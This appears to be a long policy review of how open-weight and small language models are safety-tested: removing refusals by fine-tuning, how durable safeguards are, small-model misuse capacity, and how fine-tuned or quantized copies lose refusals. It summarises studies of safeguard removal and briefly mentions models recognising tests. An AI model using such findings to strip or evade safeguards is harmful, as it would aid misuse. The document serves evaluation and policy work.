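Gpt-oss, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are now well behind the best open models, but refusals were also easy to remove in tests on newer ones. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says that her team found several open-weight models with capabilities comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step, and that nobody has a good way to test the whole path to an attack.

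After Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 and its lighter version, GLM-5.3-Flash, the models refused only 6% and 14% of harmful requests respectively, according to Ahmed. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. This repeats the 2025 pattern on a much more capable model.

Some developers have begun to test altered copies of their models before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes tests of every release candidate both as built and with its refusals removed. The second version lets testers check whether a dangerous ability is absent or only hidden. The developers also gave early access to a commercial security company and two Swiss government bodies, one of them a laboratory that specialises in chemical, biological and nuclear threats.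 The safety lead then makes a recommendation to the people who decide on release. Apertus isn't a frontier model, so developers other than the largest companies can run such tests. The review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that these tests remain rare.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with twelve open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It uses the same four SecureBio biology tests as OpenAI's study, which makes it easier to judge what a new release adds. But the models answer the knowledge questions in a single turn without tools, and browsing was one of the two main reasons that retrained gpt-oss improved at biology. The answer format also needed care, because some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions and the software then counted their correct answers as missing.

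Testers of closed models have to ask the developer for an altered version. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied one variant with its biology filters turned off and another with no biological safeguards. An early variant without filters rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders, and OpenAI corrected this before launch.

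### How long built-in protections last

Developers would have less need for these tests if they could make safeguards survive retraining. Researchers usually measure durability in fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights once using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training fails within dozens of steps. Researchers who design stronger defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

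People who invent a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind, while others try different data and settings. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to standardise the attacks, and most of the current defences it tested did badly. It also found that safety training after the main training run seemed to make models in one family harder to tamper with and models in another easier, so a result for Llama may not hold for Qwen.

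*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode as an attacker keeps training, and adds the condition that the attacker needs a model that complies and still works well. A defence can therefore succeed by making the retrained model incoherent. Testers have to measure general ability as well as compliance, or they may mistake a successful defence for a failed one.

Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data may last longer, since there is less for an attacker to recover, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI cut some biology data by about half for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which thorough filtering greatly reduced knowledge of biological threats and withstood thousands of steps of further training. But a filtered model could still answer questions about these threats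 if given the relevant textbook or paper. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes how fine-tuning can also get around filtering in specialised biology models.

A step count doesn't measure how difficult an attack would be. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they don't know whether finding suitable training data would add much delay. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that capable AI agents also reduce the need for expertise, because an attacker can have an agent do the engineering.

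### What testers still don't know how to do

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of open weights, but there is no standard procedure for it. Testers have concentrated on fine-tuning, although merging, compressing or distilling a model can also weaken its safety. Even the results of fine-tuning depend on the data, the learning rate and the length of training, and nobody can try every combination. Casper and colleagues want research into which attacks are redundant, so that testers can focus on the ones that matter. Until then, two honest testers could get very different results for the same model.

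They also worry that poor tests could reward superficial safeguards. If a regulator always used the same 200-step attack, a developer could train its model to survive 200 steps and fail at 300.

Testers also need a clearer idea of which attackers they are imitating. OpenAI assumed an adversary with at least a million dollars and its own training infrastructure, while Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals with 51 examples. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies a lack of detailed profiles of likely attackers in current testing. Without these profiles, testers can't tell whether a result applies to a lone amateur or only to a state.

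### Who could run these tests

Most organisations that can train a model can also remove a model's refusals and repeat the usual evaluations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Very large models are harder to alter. The Safety Gap Toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a server with eight high-end chips, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 763 billion.

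Training a model to be as dangerous as possible takes subject experts, private data and people who are good at reinforcement learning, as well as computing. A test that spent the full budget OpenAI assumed for an adversary would use at least a tenth of CAISI's $10 million a year. A few large developers could afford this regularly, and government institutes could probably do it for a handful of models.

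Requiring the expensive test of every small developer would make little sense, because a misuser has no reason to spend a million dollars improving a weaker model if a stronger open model is already available without refusals. A small developer could establish most of what matters by removing its model's refusals and comparing the result with existing open models. Tse and colleagues similarly limit their framework to open models near the frontier to avoid burdening everyone else.

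The exemption for small models should not cover those trained on hazardous specialist data, which could be dangerous without being generally capable. The exemption also may not last. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level.

It seems fair to ask anyone who trains a new general-purpose model and publishes its weights to run the cheap test, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same. It is harder to justify asking this of a hobbyist who uploads a compressed copy, because a test of the original may already cover most of the risk.

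A successful worst-case test also produces the dangerous model the tester feared. OpenAI kept the retrained weights private and described its training only in general terms. Dombrowski and colleagues published their software and dangerous questions but not the answers. The harm from a leak depends on how much more dangerous the altered model is than what people can already get. Leaking a copy of a public model with its refusals removed adds almost no danger, because others can make one in an afternoon. A model that experts have spent weeks training on private biology data could be more dangerous than anything available for download, and nobody could recall it after a theft. Small developers are usually the least able to protect such a file, which is another reason to leave the expensive tests to a few organisations with strong security.

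## Studies of what small models can do

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, argues that it is becoming outdated to assume that small models, here those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, are too weak to do serious harm. The case for exempting small models from expensive tests depends on that assumption. Puri's main evidence is benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models and estimates of the hardware that criminals would need to run large schemes with small models.

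### The size needed for a given score

The scores come from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's results on six public benchmarks, which cover skills such as following instructions, mathematics and graduate-level science. The best average on the leaderboard was 52%.

For each date, Puri took the models that scored above a set level and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes. At the 35% level, this size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the four other levels, and the trend looked similar on each benchmark separately. The year was probably 2024–25, because Puri consulted many of the paper's web sources in May 2025, although the paper is from January 2026.

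Using the 25th percentile keeps a single outlier from setting the trend, but it makes the result depend on which models people upload. Suppose 20 models pass the level, 18 with 70 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. The 25th percentile is 70 billion. If hobbyists then upload ten lightly altered copies of one of the small models, 12 of the 30 models have 7 billion parameters, and the 25th percentile drops to 7 billion even though nobody has made a better small model. A leaderboard with 5,000 entries probably contains many such copies, and Puri describes no adjustment for them.

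Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, found a similar rate by a different method. They estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match each new model's performance, then divided that by the new model's actual size. The best ratio doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase in a year. They note that the rate depends on the benchmarks.

### How much of the fall is real

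Both studies rely on public benchmarks, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have trained their models to do well on them. One way to check is to test the models on questions written after the developers collected their training data.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) allows a partial check. It compares several new models with Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025:

| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
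|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 89.2 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.3 | 78.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 85.2 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 36.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Memory for quantized weights (GB) | 19.2 | 7.65 | 2.3 | 0.8 | Not given |

The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, beat Gemma 3 27B by 17 points on a 2026 mathematics competition. Gemma 4's main training data stops in January 2025, so E2B can't have memorised the questions from that data, although later training could have included them. E2B also did better than Gemma 3 27B on programming problems.

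Google DeepMind says that Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches the older Gemma 3 model with a tenth of the parameters. This overstates the reduction, because the company's figure of 2.3 billion leaves out tables of stored values that bring the total to about 5 billion. Gemma 4 can also reason at length before answering, which Gemma 3 couldn't. Even so, a fivefold reduction in parameters in a little over a year is a big change.

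Human ratings are harder to train for than a fixed list of questions. On Arena, where people compare two anonymous replies, Gemma 4 31B scored 1,451 in June 2026, up from 1,366 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Fable 5 led with 1,508, which under the usual rating formula means people would prefer its reply to Gemma 4 31B's only about 58% of the time. But most people don't ask a chatbot to do very hard things, so these ratings are a poor guide to peak capability.

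Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Contamination and altered copies probably inflate Puri's tenfold figure but are unlikely to explain most of it.

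### How developers get more out of fewer parameters

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher". In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, while a version that DeepSeek trained on answers from its much larger R1 model scored 62%. If that extra training used five billion tokens, it took about 10²¹ operations by the standard formula, less than a thousandth of the number needed to train a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens.

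A count of the computing power used to train a student model leaves out what was used to train its teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats an example from Pistillo and Villalobos of how a company could exploit this. The company could train a teacher above a legal compute threshold, never release it, and sell a student whose own training falls below the threshold.

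Distillation can also inflate the trend in benchmark scores. If the teacher's answers mostly cover questions like those on the benchmark, the student's score will rise more than its general ability. The student really can solve those problems, but testers shouldn't assume it has caught up with the teacher on everything else.

Developers have also improved their training data by removing low-quality material and writing new practice material. The formula for training compute includes the number of tokens but not their quality. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter models went from 33% on GPQA-Diamond in April 2024 to 57.5% that December. Microsoft may also have trained the later model for longer, which could explain part of the gain. Unlike better data, longer training raises the compute estimate.

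A model can also use more computation each time it answers, either by reasoning at length or by making many attempts from which the user keeps the best. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and the user can check each attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). This computation happens after training, so it doesn't change the training count. It helps a lot when success is easy to check, as with a program that either works or doesn't, and much less when success is hard to check, as with medical advice.

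Quantization lets people run larger models on the same machine. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open models that could run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, and reports that the top score on one general index rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026. The model that scored 47, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters. So part of the gain came from fitting a large model onto a laptop, and a rule for "small" models would miss that part.

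Training compute is still a reasonable guide to capability within one generation of models from one developer. For example, each Gemma 4 model in the table beats the next smaller one on every test. But training compute is a poor guide across generations, so a compute limit that exempted only weak models in 2025 may exempt much stronger ones a year later.

### What it would take to run a large scheme

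Puri also estimated the hardware needed for four harmful schemes, each based on real events. Puri modelled the first, a 2015 fraud against the networking company Ubiquiti, as about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. The others were a botnet that posted roughly 65,000 tweets about the Brexit referendum, an app that made fake nude images, and phone fraud with a cloned voice.

Puri measured how much work an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, did to generate text, images and speech, then ran simulations that varied model size, message length and the duration of the scheme. Puri widened the resulting ranges tenfold in each direction to allow for what the simulations left out. For every scheme, much of the range was within the limits of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough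 for even the upper estimates.

A rough calculation shows why an M2 Ultra chip is enough for the botnet. A hundred thousand posts of 100 tokens each come to ten million tokens, or about eight tokens a second over 15 days. The chip has to read all of the model's weights once to produce each token, and it can read 800 gigabytes a second. A 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, so the chip can produce up to about 57 tokens a second. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it can produce up to about 13.

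This shows how cheaply someone could produce the material, but not whether the material would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for these schemes, but relies on other studies for evidence that they are. In one of these, by Hackenburg and colleagues, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models.

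Two of Puri's cases, the Ubiquiti theft and the Brexit botnet, were carried out without modern language models, so a hardware estimate can't show how much a small model would add. The fake-nude app DeepNude is much better evidence for Puri's argument. It was built around a lightweight image model, people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies are still used for extortion.

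Puri also argues that limiting access to computing power wouldn't stop such schemes without hurting legitimate users. This is probably right, but Puri overstates it by saying that all five legitimate tasks in the comparison need more computation than any of the schemes. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing 65,000 posts of 75 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is less than Puri's estimate for predicting the structures of 559 proteins (10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸), but hundreds of times more than the estimate for a day of call-centre transcription (10¹³ to 10¹⁴).

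### Catastrophic misuse

Small models are still far behind on the abilities that would matter most for a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. On Terminal Bench Hard, where a model completes difficult tasks by issuing commands, Gemma 4 31B scored 36% and the smaller E2B scored 3%. The gap between them is much wider on long practical tasks than on science questions, where E2B scored about half as high as the larger model.

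Small models also store fewer facts. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store a fact such as the founding year of an obscure museum in its parameters. Earlier experiments suggest that each parameter holds about two to four bits of factual knowledge, so a 4-billion-parameter model could store about one to two gigabytes of facts.

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested this with 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure. Across 93 open-weight models, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Among 100 models with known dates, accuracy for a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge followed the trend that Xiao and colleagues found. The Gemma results fit this pattern, because E2B beat Gemma 3 27B at mathematics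 but scored nearly eight points lower on MMLU-Pro, which requires more knowledge.

Biological weapons work probably depends heavily on obscure practical knowledge, so small models should be at a particular disadvantage there. But a user can give a model documents or a web browser, and browsing was one of the things that improved gpt-oss's performance on biology in OpenAI's tests. Somebody could also train a small model on specialist data, so small size doesn't prove that a model is safe.

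If models that run on a gaming graphics card still trail the frontier by about a year on general benchmarks, some of the abilities that worry governments in today's closed models could be available on home computers in 2027 or 2028. Testing a few of the best small models each year would show whether this is happening.

### Fraud and other everyday misuse

For more common harms, the number of people who use a model can matter more than its peak capability:

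expected harm = number of uses × share that go wrong × average harm when they do

A weak model that marks down job applicants with foreign names can still do damage if an employer uses it on thousands of applications. Similarly, a phishing message only has to fool a few of the people who receive it.

*GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, running each offline on 800 requests for phishing material. The requests were divided equally between websites, emails, text messages and phone scripts. Llama 3.1 8B produced usable material for 2.5% to 33.5% of requests, depending on the type, and Vicuna 13B for 84% to 98.5%. Several models wrote phishing material even though they were good at recognising such requests when asked to classify them. Most of the models date from 2023 or 2024. The researchers didn't send the messages to anyone,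 so the results measure willingness to help rather than how many people would be fooled.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) suggests that very small models may have trouble learning to refuse because safety training competes with language ability for a limited number of parameters. That is plausible for models with one or two billion parameters, but size was a poor guide to refusal in the phishing tests, where Llama 3.1 8B refused far more often than Mistral Small 24B.

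The subject of a request may affect compliance more than the choice of model does. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that five open-weight models complied with 14.7% of requests about trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. The type of harm accounted for 36% of the variation in compliance, and the choice of model for 15%. A single safety score for a small model could therefore badly mislead someone worried about one kind of misuse.

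Small models can also look safe because they are incompetent. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined ten models' responses to harmful requests in seven languages when the models didn't use a tool. Only 2% of these responses were harmful. But among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 65.5% of the responses in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole were refusals. Most of the others showed that the model hadn't understood the request or couldn't answer it. A later model with better Lao might give more harmful answers even if its safety training were just as good.

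*Scam2Prompt* (2025) found a similar problem when it tested whether models put links to scam sites into the code they write. Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters did so in 35% to 42% of cases on a benchmark for this problem. The 4-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, but it also wrote shorter programs and included fewer links of any kind.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that internal signs of recognising a test grew with size across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, so small models' results are less likely to be distorted by the models behaving differently when tested. However, the study excluded Qwen models, and Gemma 3 27B didn't fit the trend.

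### Medical advice in Hausa

A refusal test can't detect wrong answers to legitimate questions. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis for *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, each in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question was whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months can stop treatment. Stopping early can lead to drug-resistant disease.

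Two Hausa speakers independently marked the models' answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. Five local models with 4 to 9 billion parameters averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model scored 2.00 and 1.75. Extra medical training didn't help two of the local models in Hausa.

The study is small, and some of its figures are uncertain. The second marker put the local models' Hausa average at 0.18, so it isn't clear that their answers were harmful on average. The markers also disagreed about whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts as harmful. If it does, 38% of the local models' Hausa responses were harmful, and if it doesn't, 25% were, compared with 5% in English. But both markers found a very large gap between the local models and the frontier model.

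Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies with the class of model that people can run locally, but they tested only one frontier model. At least two of the local models date from 2024, so newer small models might do much better. They also didn't measure how many people in northern Nigeria get medical advice from local models. Even so, an English-language test of any of these five models would have missed the problem.

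*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of two collections, asking each question ten times. The wording of the answers changed between runs, but their meaning mostly stayed the same. Larger models gave better answers, and clinical fine-tuning made less difference than size.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that, on 200 radiology questions, a model's set-up, including the evidence it received with each question, explained more of the variation in safety than the model family did. A public test of the weights could therefore help a hospital choose a model, but the hospital would still need to test its own system.

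### The marginal-risk argument

A model's marginal risk is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

*Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, used this framing but called the quantity extremely difficult to measure. The report excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, as the executive order behind it required, but warned that newer models below that size could match older ones above it.

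The argument applies well to someone who wants to break into a company's network. That person can already download GLM-5.3, remove its refusals, and rent the hardware to run it. A new 4-billion-parameter model would add almost nothing, so a government institute would waste its time if it spent a week testing the model's cyber skills.

A fraudster who sends a million messages cares about the cost of each and may not want to leave records with a hosting company, so a small model run at home could be more attractive than a larger, more capable one on rented hardware. But many small models can already write phishing emails, so one more makes little difference. That is a reason to test a sample of popular small models, rather than every release, to see what fraudsters can do so that banks and email providers can prepare.

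The argument is much less convincing for accidental harm. A clinic with an old computer and an unreliable internet connection has to choose from the models it can run, and a better model elsewhere doesn't help its patients. The model should be compared with what those patients would otherwise do, which might be to ask a nurse, search the web or go without advice. A mediocre model could still be better than nothing, so a bad test result isn't always a reason to withhold it. But the clinic can't judge this unless somebody has tested the model in its patients' language.

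## Studies of fine-tuned and compressed copies

The clinic probably wouldn't run a model exactly as its developer released it. It might pick a copy that somebody had fine-tuned on medical text or compressed to fit an old computer, but any published test results would most likely describe the original. Unlike uploaders who remove refusals on purpose, people who make such copies usually don't mean to weaken the model's safety training, but they can do so by accident.

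### How harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples could make it comply with harmful requests more often. Later studies agreed, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that 100 harmless examples can seriously damage a model's safety. Screening the training data for toxic content doesn't help, because these examples contain none.

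Wang and colleagues followed a model's parameters through training to see what goes wrong. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful answers. The difference between that copy's parameters and the original's gives a direction, V, in which the model becomes more dangerous. They then fine-tuned the original on ordinary material and calculated how far it had drifted in that direction:

drift after t steps = (θₜ − θ₀) · V ÷ |V|

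Here θ₀ is the list of parameters before fine-tuning and θₜ is the list after t steps.

In one study, Qwen3-8B drifted in the dangerous direction throughout fine-tuning on 5,000 everyday instructions and answers. By the time the drift reached about 6, the model's safety score, which came from another model trained to rate answers, had fallen only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Someone who tested the model early in training and extrapolated would have badly underestimated the damage.

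### A census of small models' copies

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) ranked text-generation models with 1 to 2 billion parameters by the number of published derivatives that Hugging Face recorded for each on 7 January 2026. The seven models in their ranking had 3,591 derivatives: 2,121 fine-tuned models, 862 adapters (small files of changes added to the original weights), 554 quantized versions and 54 merges. Four of the seven accounted for 96% of the total, led by Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with 1,717.

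Few of the people who made these copies wrote anything about safety. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters based on the four leading models and kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained relevant keywords. They used a language model to look for safety information in those cards and found it in 147, or 5.5% of the whole collection. A card could apparently count even if its only safety information was that the uploader had removed the model's refusals.

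They then tested 14 models from the Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B groups, plus five with 8 billion parameters and five with 27 billion. Each group included the developer's own chat model for comparison. The prompts came from 15 public benchmarks, and three language models graded the answers by majority vote. The table shows the copies' average score minus the original's, in points out of 100, so a negative number means the copies did worse.

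| Original | Copies tested | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

These results don't support a general rule that fine-tuning makes models less safe. The copies of Qwen3-1.7B refused harmful requests about as often as the original, but they also refused many more harmless ones. The score of one copy, trained to use software tools, rose 18 points on harmful requests but fell 30 points on harmless ones, so a test with only harmful requests would have shown a large improvement.

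The 4.9-point drop for Llama-3.2-1B is also less alarming than it looks. One of the eight "copies" is the raw model from which Meta made the chat version, and excluding it reduces the average drop to 3.1 points. Most of the remaining drop comes from one copy, which lost 14.2 points even though its maker had trained it on a content-safety dataset. The other six lost 1.3 points on average, and one of them gained 6.2.

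The measurements are also rough. A copy whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original, so either the original refused too little for the removal to matter much or the test is bad at detecting lost refusals. In a check of about 276,000 answers, all three graders agreed on only 22.4%, and nobody compared the grades with human judgements. Every model also received instructions to refuse unsafe requests, but people who download a copy may not use such instructions. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented copies to cover a mix of purposes, and they warn against reading the averages as rates for all derivatives. The study is much better evidence that copies of the same model differ from one another than that copies are usually worse.

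### Training the same models on the same tasks

Published copies differ in their training data, methods and purposes, so it is hard to tell what caused a change. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, made their own copies instead. They fine-tuned five models on four harmless tasks, using 9,000 examples for each. The tasks were sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a film review was positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from three benchmarks. This attack success rate rose from 32.21% to 39.91% on average, but the models differed a lot:

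| Model | Original (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 41.9 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 42.9 | +11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 51.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | +3.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1 | 23.7 | +0.5 |

The paper counts these as five model families, but three of them are Qwen models. The average increase was 11.5 points for the Qwen models and 2.0 for the other two, so a different selection of models could have produced a much smaller headline figure. The effect also varied by training task, and Llama-3-8B became slightly safer after training on yes-or-no questions.

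A second grader, used only for Qwen2.5-7B, also flagged more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with the count rising from 56 (2.3%) to 80 (3.3%) in a sample of 2,400. These rates are about a tenth of the main grader's for the same model, so the increase itself is more believable than either grader's rates.

### When a broken model looks dangerous

Graders can also mistake nonsense for harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied this for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on several harmless tasks and gave each copy 1,840 harmful requests. They also measured how well each copy did its new task and whether its replies to the harmful requests made sense.

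For the last of these they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text looks to a reference model, in this case the old model GPT-2:

perplexity = exp(−average of the log probabilities of the tokens)

If the reference model gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Garbled text has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

One task was a set of multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter, and some copies trained on it also answered harmful requests with a single letter. A reply of "B" does not help an attacker, but the grader, Llama Guard 3, marked many such replies as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B. Training Qwen3-4B on yes-or-no questions appeared to cut its rate to 5.2%, but that drop may be no more reliable than the increases.

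The results were less worrying for the copies trained to write out their reasoning in full sentences. The main comparison included eight of these, two for each model. The rate of harmful answers rose by less than two points in four of them and fell in the other four. Even these results depend on which questions are asked. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics problems looked clearly safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

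This is a reason to doubt some of the increase reported in *SafeGene*. All four of its tasks have very short answers, its main results include no measure of coherence, and the largest increases were in Qwen models, the family that also had the largest swings in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The second grader's agreement suggests the increase isn't purely an error. Still, anyone who tests a fine-tuned copy should read some of its answers before reporting a score.

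### Compressed copies

Quantization compresses a model without adding training data, so the person making the copy may check only that its answers are still good. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough to show the copy is safe, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters and 45 compressed versions of them.

In nine of the 45 copies, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a four-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Someone who checked only quality would have approved all nine. A second grading model relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and none of the nine results changed.

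The compression method made a large difference. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common ways of reducing parameters to four bits. Q4_K_M, a popular four-bit setting for GGUF files, did not change the graded refusal rate by more than 2.7 points in any of the six models.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) investigated why results vary so much. Kaya first compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their eight-bit versions, which are almost identical to the originals. The grader's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, but about equally in both directions, so the overall rates barely moved. A tester who counted changed verdicts would have reported an effect where there was none.

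Two of the three four-bit versions changed, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer when Kaya wrote the first few words. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have done this. If W is the original list of parameters and E is the rounding error that quantization adds, a tester can build a series of altered models:

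altered parameters = W + s × E

The rounding error is multiplied by s, so setting s to 1 gives the ordinary four-bit version, 2 doubles the error and −1 reverses it. The change in behaviour grew roughly in proportion to s and reversed when s was negative. Random errors of the same size also shifted the models' behaviour by up to several points, but these shifts averaged out close to zero. So the pattern of rounding matters, and different software rounds differently. The Q4_K_M format had no detectable effect on Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B, but another format with the same number of bits per parameter did change Qwen2.5-3B.

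These are all small models, and larger ones may tolerate rounding better. But a user can't tell from the label "four-bit" on a download page whether the original model's refusal results still apply.

### Testing one model for a whole family

Since four models account for nearly all the derivatives in Han and Takahashi's ranking, an assurance scheme could test those four thoroughly and apply the results to their copies. This would work reasonably well for general capability. All 12 of the smaller models that Han and Takahashi compared with a chat original scored below that original on knowledge and reasoning, though they treat the drop as weak evidence at this size because the original Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9 out of 100. The approach would work less well for whatever task the copy's maker trained it to do. In the Canadian study, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on yes-or-no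 questions from 42% to 87%.

Refusals carry over to derived models much less reliably. Among the true derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, scores on harmful requests ranged from 14 points below the original's to 6 points above, so an average for the family would mislead users of the models at either end.

A family could perhaps share a repair instead. Han and Takahashi calculated a small patch from each original chat model and added it to the copies without retraining them. The patch raised the Llama copies' average score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, but three of the eight did worse overall. *SafeGene* uses an adapter that needs a light adjustment for each copy. It reduced the average attack success rate to 28.44%, below that of the original models, with almost no loss of accuracy on the four tasks. Someone would still have to apply the repair to each copy and check that it worked.

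### Deciding when to retest

A scheme could instead require a new test only after certain changes. Ideally, a regulator would set a threshold, such as the share of parameter values changed, and exempt copies below it, but nobody has found a measure that works. Han and Takahashi measured the change in one layer of each copy and found that it was 18.3% in two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, although one lost 14.3 points across the four subjects and the other lost 1.2. A limit on training steps would also be unreliable if safety can remain stable for a while and then collapse, as it did in Qwen3-8B.

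The safest policy is therefore to retest every new set of weights, but a full evaluation each time would be impractical. For refusals, a tester can instead give the original and the copy the same prompts and count the answers that changed. In Kaya's jailbreak test, 54 of 400 prompts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way, a net change of 10.3 percentage points with a standard error of about two. Using different prompts for each model would require sets about three times as large for the same precision. Kadadekar suggests an even simpler first check that looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline version and cleared the other 23, although Kadadekar set the cut-off using the same data.

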